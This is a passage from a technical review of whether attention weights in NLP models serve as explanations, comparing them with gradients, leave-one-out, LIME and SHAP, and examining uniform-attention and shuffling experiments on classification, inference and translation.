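Jain and Wallace acknowledged that many irrelevant words could add noise to tau and make the correlations look too low. They gave two reasons to doubt that noise was the main problem.

Leave-one-out and gradients agree with each other better than either agrees with attention. Their correlation is more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than the one between attention and gradients. This has been used to argue that noise from irrelevant words does not explain attention's weaker correlations, since such noise should lower all of the correlations equally. The one exception was SNLI, where leave-one-out agreed with attention about as well as, or better than, it agreed with gradients.

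This argument assumes that all the measures put irrelevant words in random order. But gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the same output responds to a word, one for a tiny change and the other for a deletion. Both can rank "film" slightly above "the" even when neither word matters in practice. Attention weights could match both measures on the few important words and still get a much lower tau because they order the rest differently. The comparison shows that attention ranks the words differently overall, but not whether the difference is at the top of the ranking, where it would mislead a reader, or further down.

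The other reason is that the averaging encoder has much higher correlations, by about 0.375 on average with leave-one-out. Jain and Wallace reason that if the metric were too noisy, these correlations should be low as well.

### Why averaging encoders score high

The high correlations of the averaging encoder follow largely from its design. Let $h_t$ be the encoded vector of word $t$, let $\theta$ be the classifier's parameters, and let $z = \theta \cdot \sum_s \alpha_s h_s$ be the score that goes into the logistic function. Word $t$ affects only $h_t$, so if the attention weights are fixed, the derivative has to pass through $\alpha_t$. Leaving aside a possible bias term in the encoder, the derivative times the word's vector gives

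$$g_t \propto \alpha_t \, \lvert \theta \cdot h_t \rvert .$$

The slope of the logistic function is the same for every word and doesn't affect the ranking. Leave-one-out has nearly the same form. Deleting word $t$ divides all the other weights by $1-\alpha_t$, so the context vector $c$ becomes $(c - \alpha_t h_t)/(1-\alpha_t)$, and the score changes by

$$\Delta z_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\; \theta \cdot (c - h_t).$$

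Both importance measures therefore multiply the attention weight, or an increasing function of it, by a second quantity. This alone can produce a substantial tau, even if the second quantity is unrelated to attention. If $\alpha_t$ and $\lvert\theta \cdot h_t\rvert$ are independent and their logarithms are normally distributed with the same spread, the expected tau between $\alpha_t$ and $g_t$ is 0.5. If the logarithm of $\alpha_t$ has twice the spread of the other, tau is 0.70, about as high as the values Jain and Wallace found on SST and the tweets.

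The agreement is real, because a word in an averaging encoder can't contribute much without a large weight. But the comparison isn't evidence against the noise objection, because the same factor $\alpha_t$ orders the unimportant words in both rankings and so leaves little noise. In the recurrent model, a word can also affect the output through the vectors at other positions, so $\alpha_t$ no longer determines its importance.

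The averaging encoder also answered questions markedly worse than the recurrent one, although it did about as well on classification. This is unsurprising, because in "Sandra travelled to the garden. John travelled to the kitchen", its vector for "garden" is the same whoever went there, so it can't connect the place with Sandra. Its tau of 0.84 on two-fact bAbI is the highest in the table, but this kind of model is badly suited to the task.

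### The same factor in transformers

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the gradient for a transformer classifier with a single attention layer, this time letting the attention weights vary. For one head it is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell \Big( v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s \Big) W_k^\top q \right].$$

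Here $e_t$ is the word's input vector, $v_t = W_v e_t$ is the vector the layer averages, $W_k$ transforms $e_t$ for scoring against the query $q$, $d$ is the length of the scored vectors, and $W_\ell$ is the final classifier. The first term in the brackets is the word's direct contribution, and the second is its effect on the weights. Both are multiplied by $\alpha_t$, so this factor appears whether or not attention is held fixed, as Jain and Wallace chose to do. Lopardo and colleagues say that this factor can partly explain the correlation between gradients and attention. They also found $\alpha_t$ in the main term of LIME's scores for long texts, multiplied by $W_\ell v_t$.

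Lopardo and colleagues nevertheless prefer gradients and LIME to attention weights. Attention weights don't show whether $W_\ell v_t$ is zero, in which case the classifier discards the word however much weight it has, or negative, in which case the word counts against the label. They also warn that their result may not hold for deeper models.

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) provide some evidence on deeper models in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 336 attention heads. For each word in a document, they averaged the attention it received over all heads and output positions, weighted by the size of the vector each head passed on. They compared the result with the word's total influence, defined as the size of the derivatives of all the model's outputs with respect to that word, after removing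 the average effect of position.

Over 85 documents, the mean Spearman correlation (the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks) was 0.635, compared with 0.534 for the plain attention weights. Spearman correlations are usually higher than tau on the same data. If the scores were normally distributed, 0.534 would correspond to a tau of about 0.37, roughly what Jain and Wallace found for recurrent film-review classifiers. The two results are only loosely comparable, because Maiorca and colleagues measured influence on the predictions at every position in a document, while Jain and Wallace measured importance for a single label.

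Maiorca and colleagues calculated word influence in Mamba and RWKV-4, two language models that have no attention mechanism, and compared it with the attention in other models. The agreement was similar to that found for a transformer's word influence. Some words in a document evidently matter to almost any language model, and attention weights tend to be larger on those words. Attention can therefore correlate with influence even when the attention weights play no part in producing it.

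### When the other measures disagree

The comparisons so far treat gradients or leave-one-out as a standard. In 2021, Neely and colleagues asked whether established importance measures agree with one another. They used LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP, one based on Integrated Gradients and the other on DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, while DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on those two inputs.

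They trained a recurrent model like that of Jain and Wallace and a small transformer, DistilBERT, on two film-review datasets and three pair-sequence datasets. Two of the pair-sequence datasets are for inference, and in the third the model must decide whether two Quora questions are duplicates. For the recurrent model they used the raw attention weights. For DistilBERT they used attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers into one score per word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau on 500 test examples from each dataset.

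| Mean tau | Recurrent model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Established measures with each other | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with established measures | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In the recurrent model, the established measures correlate better with each other than with attention, as Jain and Wallace found for leave-one-out and gradients. The opposite holds in DistilBERT, a transformer. On SST-2, a sentence-level review dataset, the tau between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT is 0.87 for the recurrent model and 0.05 for DistilBERT. If low correlation with other measures discredits attention, the DistilBERT results would discredit the established measures too.

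Neely and colleagues also compared tasks. Averaged over all the methods, tau for the recurrent model was 0.42 on single-sequence tasks and 0.23 on pair-sequence tasks. Most of the comparisons in those averages don't involve attention. Among those that do, average tau was 0.18 on single-sequence tasks and 0.19 on pair-sequence tasks. The large overall difference comes from the established measures, which agree closely about film reviews and much less about pairs of texts, so it isn't evidence that attention explains classification better than inference.

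These figures also do not test the proposal by Vashishth and colleagues that attention weights are informative when the query depends on the input. Neely, Schouten and colleagues explain in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), a later paper on the same experiment, that their recurrent model had no such query. In tasks with pairs of texts, the model computed attention for each text separately, from that text's own word vectors, and compared the texts only afterwards. These tasks therefore used the same kind of attention as the single-text tasks.

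Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention as an explanation. They cite the disagreement between established measures and a sentence from SST-2 where the methods' heatmaps look much alike. Nearly all the methods highlight "technically" in that sentence, but the average tau between them is 0.01. They also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists, for the reason given earlier about the two words that make a contradiction.

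Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, object to the last point. They argue that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. That follows only if both methods are meant to measure the same thing. Leave-one-out and gradients are not, so in a nonlinear model both can be right and still rank the words differently. When they do, neither ranking can be treated as the only correct ranking of the words' importance.

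Neely and colleagues originally concluded that, without an independent correct answer, rank correlation only shows whether two rankings are similar. That is hard to dispute. They later suggested having people check whether explanations match human intuition for the use at hand, alongside other diagnostic tests. This advice is weaker because the human check tests only plausibility.

### Pearson's r

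Jukić and colleagues think part of the disagreement comes from the choice of coefficient. They recommend Pearson's $r$, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks. For example, in the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great", one method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06. Another gives "great" 0.80 and the other words scores that fall from 0.06 to 0.01. Tau is −0.43 because 15 of the 21 word pairs are in reverse order, but Pearson's $r$ is 0.99 because the gap between "great" and the other words is much larger than the differences among those words. The signed scores for "the film was dull" similarly have a tau of 0 and an $r$ above 0.99.

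On four single-sequence datasets, Jukić and colleagues compared DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and their two SHAP variants, again in a recurrent model and DistilBERT. The average $r$ was higher than the average tau in every case. For example, the average $r$ was 0.65 and the average tau 0.50 for the recurrent model on SST, and they were 0.36 and 0.18 for DistilBERT on IMDB. They took this as a sign that unimportant differences in rank had lowered tau.

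But $r$ is usually higher than tau. For normally distributed scores, $r = \sin(\pi\tau/2)$, so a tau of 0.50 corresponds to an $r$ of 0.71, and 0.18 corresponds to 0.28. The recurrent model's $r$ is no higher than the formula gives for its tau, and DistilBERT's is only slightly higher. The conversion is rough because importance scores are not normally distributed, but most of the apparent improvement could come from the two measures' different scales. Neely and colleagues also report that Pearson and Spearman correlations gave similar results to tau.

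The experiment also leaves attention out, since it compares only the other measures with each other. On a dataset of objective and subjective sentences, those measures agreed less on easily learned examples (average $r$ of 0.28) than on ambiguous ones (0.48). Jukić and colleagues suggest that easy examples contain so much evidence that small changes barely affect the output, which leaves gradient-based methods little to measure. As with the review containing five damning words, a low correlation may be most likely where the model's decision is most obvious to a reader.

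Pearson's $r$ also has a weakness, because a single large score can determine it. If attention weights and an importance measure both give "great" most of the total score, $r$ will be near 1 even if they differ on every other word, including a "not" with a modest score. Pearson's $r$ also requires comparable scores. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use importance measures at work, and 24 said that the values from different methods are not directly comparable.

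### Comparing only the top words

Of those 25 data scientists, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information, and they typically looked at the first five to ten. Krishna and colleagues turned this into a measure called feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ words that two rankings have in common. A stricter version, rank agreement, counts a shared word only if it has the same position in both rankings.

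Jain and Wallace conceded that attention might agree strongly with other measures on the top $k$ words only, but said $k$ would be hard to define. The choice matters because overlap increases with $k$ even when rankings are random. In a text of $n$ words, two random rankings share an average of $k/n$ of their top $k$ words. If the text has 21 words, that is 19% of the top 4 and 48% of the top 10. Krishna and colleagues set $k$ to 11 for news texts from AG News, a quarter of the average length, so chance gives a feature agreement of about 0.25. Two closely related gradient methods reached 0.61. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but random rankings would score only about 0.02.

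Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, let $k$, the number of words counted as important, vary by sentence. A word counts as important if its score is higher than both its neighbors' scores and the sentence's average. They tested this rule on six importance measures for DistilBERT, using the inference pairs of e-SNLI, where people highlighted four words on average. The rule selected about 4.5 words for a SHAP method and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. It improved agreement for the two methods that had agreed least with the others, but its benefit over a fixed $k$ shrank as the fixed $k$ approached the human average and disappeared above 5.

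Their agreement measure finds the share of methods that selected each word, then averages these shares over all words that at least one method selected. Two methods with no selected word in common therefore still score 0.5. The neighbor rule can also drop one of two adjacent words that both matter, such as "not" and "good". A follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), keeps the rule and describes the problem it is meant to solve, which is that a small $k$ can leave out important words while a large $k$ artificially raises agreement.

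Rank-biased overlap avoids a single cut-off. It averages the overlap between two rankings' top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on, with weights that shrink further down the list. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses it alongside tau and Spearman's correlation to compare rankings of training examples. Applied to attention, it would give little weight to the order of "the" and "film", but instead of choosing $k$, the analyst has to choose how quickly the weights shrink.

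## Whether the model needs its attention weights

Researchers can test whether a model needs its attention weights by giving every word the same weight and measuring how much worse the model does. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If a classifier is just as accurate with equal weights, its accuracy can't come from favouring some words over others, so a heatmap of its weights explains little.

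### The uniform-attention baseline

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained Jain and Wallace's recurrent classifier on six of the classification datasets, once with ordinary attention and once with every attention weight fixed at $1/n$. They kept the weights fixed during both training and testing, so the encoder and the classifier could adapt to them. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Loss |
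|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

"Attention is not not Explanation" concludes that AG News and 20 Newsgroups are not useful for deciding whether attention explains a model's predictions, and drops both from its later experiments. It treats SST as borderline and keeps it.

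Length probably explains part of the loss on Diabetes. In an average discharge summary, uniform attention multiplies each word's vector by 1/1,858, so one informative word adds almost nothing to the context vector unless the encoder has copied it to many other positions. In a 19-word SST sentence, the multiplier is 1/19. This dilution would do the most harm where a few words signal the label, as Jain and Wallace suspect is the case for Diabetes. But the anemia summaries are even longer and the loss there is smaller, so length can't be the only cause.

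The baseline compares two separately trained models, and Neely and colleagues point out that a recurrent model may solve the task differently once its attention is disabled. A small drop in performance therefore shows that this kind of model can manage the task without selective weights, but not that the model with learned weights ignores them. Testing that requires changing the attention weights after training.

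### The argument that attention in classification is a gate

Vashishth and colleagues offer a general reason why classifiers should be able to do without their attention weights. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In a single-sequence task the query is fixed, so the attention weights depend on one text only.
2. A layer that multiplies its input by numbers computed from that same input is a gating unit, so attention in these tasks is a gate.
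3. The weights of a gate do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.
4. One should therefore expect them to correlate poorly with importance measures, and expect the output to survive when someone shuffles them.

To show that attention is a gate, they start from the usual formula for a gating unit,

$$h(X) = f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X)),$$

where $X$ holds the input vectors, $\sigma$ squashes each gate value into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. If $f$ leaves the vectors unchanged, $g$ is the attention score, and a softmax takes the place of $\sigma$, the result is the attention layer before it adds up the words. They say that this reduction fails for pair-sequence and generation tasks, because there the score also depends on a second text or on the decoder's state.

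Reducing attention to a gate is mostly sound, except that softmax weights must add up to a fixed total, whereas ordinary gates open independently. But the reduction proves less than it seems to, because it also applies to inference models. For any one hypothesis, the query is constant, and the layer again multiplies each premise vector by a number. The kinds of task differ in what controls the gate, which in inference includes the hypothesis.

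The weak point is the claim that a gate can't reflect the model's reasoning, for which Vashishth and colleagues give almost no argument beyond the name. A gate may well give the most weight to the decisive words. The classifier for "the film was dull" had a fixed query, so its attention layer was a gate, yet it put 0.74 of the weight on "dull", the word whose deletion changed the output most. Jain and Wallace's classifiers with an averaging encoder are a more serious counterexample. They fit the gating formula exactly as well as the recurrent classifiers do, but their attention weights correlated far more strongly with gradients. The gate alone therefore can't explain the lower correlations in recurrent classifiers.

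Other work on classification also treats the weights as informative to a degree. *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) analyses each word by a polarity score and an attention score, and describes the attention score as a global assessment of the word's significance. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019), which Vashishth and colleagues cite in support of their position, concludes that attention "noisily predicts" how important parts of the input are to a model but is not a fail-safe indicator.

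In a more direct test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights of the trained recurrent classifier and imposed them on a simpler one, which transforms each word independently of its neighbours. On IMDB, the simple classifier reached an F1 of 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.905 with the borrowed ones. On Diabetes, the three scores were 0.404, 0.699 and 0.753. The borrowed weights also did best on SST, by a small margin. The recurrent model hardly needed its attention weights on that dataset, yet they still marked words that helped the simple classifier.

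That result has another possible explanation, because the recurrent model computed the weights after reading the whole text. It could have given more weight to praise in reviews it would classify as positive and to complaints in the others. The weights would then convey its prediction to the simple classifier, which would benefit even if the weights overstated how much each word had mattered.

Vashishth and colleagues illustrate what they mean by a gate with this example: "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." The highest weights fall on "great", "too" and "bad", so the layer gives high weights to opinionated words, whether positive or negative. A reader who took "bad" as a reason for a positive label would be misled. But an importance measure that ignores the direction of a word's effect, as Jain and Wallace's did, might well rank these words at the top too.

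### Changing the weights before and after training

Vashishth and colleagues tested their argument on all three kinds of task. They retrained each model with uniform weights, and separately made the ordinary model's weights uniform only at test time. They also shuffled the learned weights among the words. The table shows the results for additive attention. Translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The other scores are accuracies in percent.

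| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform, retrained | Uniform at test time only | Shuffled at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
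| bAbI, one fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| bAbI, two facts | 95.8 | −47.4 | −60.4 | −68.3 |
| bAbI, three facts | 92.8 | −48.4 | −62.1 | −66.7 |
| Translation, Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| Translation, News Commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Classifiers retrained with uniform weights lose about half a point on average, including a second set of models that use the hierarchical attention of Yang and colleagues. The paper's text gives the average relative loss in classification as 0.1%, but the figures in its table work out to about 0.6%. The text's figures for the other two kinds of task, 49.5% and 51.2%, match the tables. A second form of attention in translation gave nearly the same losses, so the losses there range from 8.7 to 10.6 BLEU points.

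In classification, the gap between the retrained models and those altered after training matters as much as the contrast between tasks. On Yelp, a retrained model loses half a point, while a model that learned its own weights loses 7.8 points when they are shuffled, and the hierarchical version loses 10.7. These classifiers depended modestly on their weights, even though they could have learned to do without them. On IMDB, where guessing would get half the reviews right, the loss of 5.1 points is about an eighth of the model's accuracy above chance.

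Accuracy doesn't reflect changes in output that don't flip the label, so Jain and Wallace had also looked at single predictions. They shuffled a text's weights 100 times, left the encoded vectors alone, and recorded the median change in the output, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new label probabilities). For many texts the change was small even though one word had a very large weight. Texts about patients with diabetes were the main exception. When Vashishth and colleagues repeated the test, classifiers' outputs changed little even when the top weight was above 0.75, while the outputs for inference, question answering and translation changed much more. They found the same contrast when they compared zeroing the largest weight with zeroing a random one.

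### A manual check on shuffled weights

Vashishth and colleagues also had annotators evaluate the weights on one dataset of each kind, IMDB and bAbI. The annotators saw a mix of 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled ones, and judged whether the three words with the most weight were relevant to the prediction. Agreement between annotators was high, with a kappa of 0.84 on IMDB and 0.82 on bAbI.

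| | Top words relevant | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original weights | 84% | 91% |
| IMDB, shuffled weights | 12% | 84% |
| bAbI, original weights | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI, shuffled weights | 22% | 24% |

With the original weights, people found the top words relevant in both film reviews and bAbI questions. Shuffling the weights made the top words look meaningless, but the model still labelled most film reviews correctly, while it got most bAbI answers wrong. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning in pair-sequence tasks but not in single-sequence ones.

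The annotators' judgments can't support that conclusion by themselves, because they measure plausibility. Only the last column concerns the model, and it repeats the shuffling test on a smaller sample. It shows that the review classifier can reach the same label from a different mixture of its vectors. This is expected if a review contains several words that are each enough to determine the label, or if the vectors at other positions also contain information about those words. In either case, the original weights could still be on words that matter.

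### How the hypothesis reaches the classifier

The equations suggest that the losses on SNLI occur because uniform weights remove the hypothesis from the classifier's input, so the losses are weaker evidence that inference needs attention than they appear. In the additive model of Vashishth and colleagues, the encoded hypothesis serves as the query, but the classifier receives only the context vector, the weighted sum of the premise vectors $h_i$. The premise and the hypothesis have separate encoders, so no $h_i$ contains information about the hypothesis, which can affect the output only by changing the weights $\alpha_i$. When every weight is $1/n$, the context vector is the plain average of the premise vectors, and the model has to judge whether the hypothesis follows without any information about it.

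This is inferred from the published equations rather than reported by Vashishth and colleagues, but the numbers fit it closely. With uniform attention, accuracy on SNLI is 75.7 − 41.8 = 33.9%. Always choosing the most common of the three labels would score 34.3%, by Jain and Wallace's count of the test set. On MultiNLI, which has the same three labels, accuracy with uniform attention is 34.5%.

The CNN results fit too. The model retrained with uniform weights answers 32.6% of the questions correctly. Hermann and colleagues found that the most frequent name in a CNN article is the right answer 30.5% of the time, so a model could come close to 32.6% without the question by always choosing that name. Taken literally, the notation in Vashishth and colleagues' paper puts the attention on the question instead of the article. This is probably a slip, because a model that saw only the question could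 hardly reach 32.6% when names are replaced by reshuffled markers and each article has about 25 candidates. On the bAbI stories, roughly half the answers are still correct. Guessing among the places in a short story may do as well, but Vashishth and colleagues report no baseline without the question.

Shuffling the weights has almost the same effect, because the hypothesis no longer determines which premise words get the most weight. So the large changes in the permutation tests don't show that the right premise words had the largest weights. Such changes would occur in any model of this design that had learned to use the hypothesis at all.

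In translation, the loss in performance under uniform attention is better evidence that the task itself calls for selective weights. The decoder still receives the average of the source words and still has the words it has written so far. It loses only the ability to draw on different source words at different steps. The model keeps two thirds of its BLEU score on Multi30k, a set of image descriptions, but less than a third on News Commentary.

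### Weights as a message

The missing route also affects how to interpret unaltered attention weights. In the earlier example, the premise "the man is asleep" contradicts the hypothesis "the man is awake". A second hypothesis, "the man is sleeping", follows from the same premise. The premise vectors are the same for both hypotheses, so if the attention weights were also the same, the context vector would be too, and the model would have to give both hypotheses the same label. To label both correctly, the model must weight the premise words differently for each hypothesis, even though "asleep" is the word that determines both labels.

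For instance, suppose the classifier uses one coordinate, which is 1 for "asleep" and 0 for the other words, and answers "contradiction" when the weighted sum is above 0.5 and "entailment" otherwise. With "awake" in the hypothesis, a weight of 0.9 on "asleep" correctly gives "contradiction". With "sleeping", the weight on "asleep" has to stay below 0.5, so most of the attention must go to "the", "man" and "is". A heatmap would then make "asleep" look unimportant. But changing it to "awake" in the premise would reverse the relation between the texts, and a model that has learned the task would have to raise the weight on that word and change its answer.

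In such a model, the attention layer makes the comparison and passes the result to the classifier through its weights. Because the model needs the weights for this, they can't serve only as a ranking of the premise words. The distortion may be less crude in a real model, which has many coordinates and may need only moderate shifts in weight. Still, the argument of Vashishth and colleagues depends on a link between needing the weights and being able to read them as reasons, and the example shows that this link does not always hold.

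Jain and Wallace's models for inference and question answering have the same design, in which the classifier receives only the context vector. Those models presumably depended on their attention weights just as much, yet their correlations on question answering were lower than on most of the classification datasets.

### Models that keep a second route

Vashishth and colleagues also tried a variant with conditional encoding, in which the hypothesis encoder starts from the final state of the premise encoder. The query then depends on both texts, but the premise vectors still contain nothing about the hypothesis, because the premise is encoded first. If the classifier again receives only the weighted sum of these vectors, uniform attention should again reduce its accuracy to chance. The variant's accuracy on SNLI falls by 44.2 points, from 78.1% with learned weights to 33.9% with uniform ones,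 the same as without conditional encoding.

They took the idea from Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, whose original model differs in one respect. Its classifier receives

$$h^* = \tanh(W^p c + W^x h_N),$$

where $h_N$ is the last state of the hypothesis encoder, which by then has read both texts. With this second term, a model could label the pair even if its attention were useless. Rocktäschel and colleagues trained a version with no attention layer, and it reached 80.9% on SNLI, against 82.3% with attention. Scoring the premise afresh for every word of the hypothesis raised the accuracy to 83.5%. The benefit of attention was therefore between 1.4 and 2.6 points, not 44. They themselves warned against reading too much into the weights, since nothing forces the model to rely only on what attention provides.

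The contrast is similar for the CNN questions. The Attentive Reader of Hermann and colleagues also has a second route, which carries the question. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016) lists its test accuracy as 63.0%, almost the same as that of Vashishth and colleagues' model. The Deep LSTM Reader, which reads the article and question as one long sequence without attention, scores 57.0%. This gap of 6 points is much smaller than 30.8 points, though it is only a rough measure of attention's effect because the two readers also differ in other ways.

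Neely and colleagues ran a true uniform baseline on models whose classifier receives input from both texts. In their recurrent model, the classifier receives the context vectors of both texts, along with the difference and product of those vectors.

| Dataset | Recurrent, learned | Recurrent, uniform | DistilBERT, learned | DistilBERT, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.807 | 0.804 | 0.871 | 0.770 |
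| MultiNLI | 0.667 | 0.659 | 0.779 | 0.599 |
| Quora | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.832 |
| IMDB | 0.872 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.879 |
| SST-2 | 0.826 | 0.823 | 0.842 | 0.823 |

Uniform attention lowers the recurrent model's score by less than a point on every dataset, whether the task has one text or two. This result alone isn't a fair test of Vashishth and colleagues' proposal, because the recurrent model has no query from the other text. In Rocktäschel and colleagues' model, the query does depend on the hypothesis, and attention still adds little to the score.

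A cleaner experiment would use a design like the one in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025), which scores each text's words against the encoding of the other text and gives the classifier both weighted sums. Making those weights uniform would remove the selection of words, but the classifier would still receive information from both texts.

### Transformers

The DistilBERT columns show a difference between tasks. Uniform attention lowers accuracy by 10 points on SNLI and 18 on MultiNLI, but only 1 to 2 on sentiment. The model and the route are the same for all five datasets, so the explanation above doesn't apply. The model still has information about the hypothesis, since 77% on SNLI is far above guessing. With uniform weights, every position receives the same average of the whole sequence. The model can still detect that "asleep" and "awake" both occur,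 but it can't use "awake" to look up its counterpart in the premise. Such lookups evidently help with comparing two texts but hardly help with judging the sentiment of a review.

The sizes of these losses are less certain. DistilBERT was pre-trained with learned attention, and its other parameters may not have time to adjust during a short round of further training on one task. That would inflate all the losses, though it's hard to see why it would inflate them five or ten times as much for inference.

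Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in BERT, one layer after another, which hurt performance on every kind of task, including classification. They explain that the gating argument doesn't apply to self-attention because the weights depend on the token that serves as the query. A simpler explanation for why their result differs so much from the 1 to 2 point change in DistilBERT is that they altered BERT after training, when each layer had been trained on the usual output of the one before, while Neely and colleagues let DistilBERT adapt. As on Yelp, a model can learn to depend on weights that the task doesn't require.

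Shuffling did the most damage to their translation transformer in the first layer of the decoder and in the weights that connect it to the encoder. They attribute this to information nearly ceasing to flow from encoder to decoder, which would also explain their SNLI results.

Later work shows that the answer can also depend on how many layers are altered. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) forced uniform attention between rows on parts of TabICLv2, a transformer for tables of data. Doing this in any two neighbouring blocks lowered average accuracy over 49 datasets by at most about 4 points. TabICLv2 isn't a language model, but the result suggests caution when reading a heatmap from a single layer, because other layers may make up for that layer's weights.

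A model may even learn uniform weights on its own. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) trained a transformer on transitive inference, working out how two items compare from comparisons with items in between. The transformer's attention weights became almost uniform, and the paper derives why that helps it generalize on this task. So a task can require combining several pieces of information without any benefit from giving one of them more attention weight.

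### What the task contributes

SNLI appears in five of these designs, which makes it possible to hold the task fixed and vary the model.

| Model | Weights depend on the other text | Hypothesis has another route | Accuracy with learned attention | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vashishth and colleagues, additive | Yes | No | 75.7% | 33.9% |
| Vashishth and colleagues, conditional | Yes | Apparently not | 78.1% | 33.9% |
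| Rocktäschel and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 82.3% | 80.9% (no attention layer) |
| Neely and colleagues, recurrent | No | Yes | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Neely and colleagues, DistilBERT | Yes | Yes, within one joined sequence | 87.1% | 77.0% |

On the same task, giving up learned attention can lower the score by anywhere from 0.3 to 44.2 points. Most of the contrast that Vashishth and colleagues found between classification and inference is therefore due to the route. A smaller part is due to the task, and the best estimate of it comes from DistilBERT. Uniform attention removes 3% to 6% of DistilBERT's above-chance performance on sentiment, 19% on SNLI and 40% on MultiNLI.

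Something about the datasets affects how closely attention weights correlate with importance measures, whether or not the model needs the weights. If needing them made them better explanations, the correlation should be higher where removing them hurts performance more. DistilBERT's results partly fit this pattern. Attention's average tau with the other measures is lowest on SST-2, at 0.10, and highest on MultiNLI, at 0.22, but it is 0.19 on IMDB, where removing the weights hurts least. The recurrent model hardly needs its attention on any dataset, yet MultiNLI again has one of the highest values, at 0.24, and SST-2 one of the lowest, at 0.13.

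## Text classification: repeated evidence and encoder mixing

In text classification, attention weights can correlate poorly with importance measures for two reasons. The first is repeated evidence, as in the review with five damning words, which makes the importance scores unreliable even though the weights may be right. The second is encoder mixing, the spread of information between positions in the encoder, which is a problem for the weights themselves. The vector at "film" may also contain information about "dull", so a heatmap can mislead even if every weight is right for its vector.

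### One decisive word or three

Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word and passes the total through the logistic function. In one review, three words each add −3 and the others add 0, so the total is −9 and the probability of a positive label is 0.0001. Deleting one of the three raises it only to 0.0025. In another review, a single word adds +3 and the others add 0. Deleting that word lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.50. Each of the four words shifts its review's total by 3 points, but the single word's leave-one-out score is almost 200 times larger than that of any of the other three.

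Small scores scramble a ranking only when something adds noise, because the logistic function alone keeps them in order. An attention layer makes this easier because it averages vectors instead of adding them. If the three words each have a weight of 0.3 and a vector that would give −10 alone, while the other words share the remaining 0.1 and contribute nothing, the total is again −9. When one of the three is removed, the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.43, and the total only moves to −8.57.

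Deleting "the" also makes a recurrent encoder recompute the vectors for the surrounding words. If this happens to shift the total by 0.5, "the" gets a higher importance score than any of the three damning words. In the review with one decisive word, deleting that word shifts the total by 3, so a shift of 0.5 from deleting "the" couldn't change which word ranks first.

If weights of 0.3 on each damning word correlate poorly with leave-one-out here, the fault lies with leave-one-out.

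### Erasing items at the attention layer

*Is Attention Interpretable?* avoids the side effect by intervening later. Serrano and Smith set an attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran only the classifier on the new context vector. Because the encoder doesn't run again, the other vectors stay the same, but they still contain whatever the encoder had copied into them from the erased item. The classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews.

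Serrano and Smith's main results are for hierarchical recurrent models, whose last attention layer weights sentences. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, the predicted label stayed the same whether they erased the sentence with the largest weight or a random one. They found this surprising because the layer typically covers ten or fewer sentences. They think repeated evidence is part of the explanation. For example, several sentences in a question about sports may each be enough to identify its topic.

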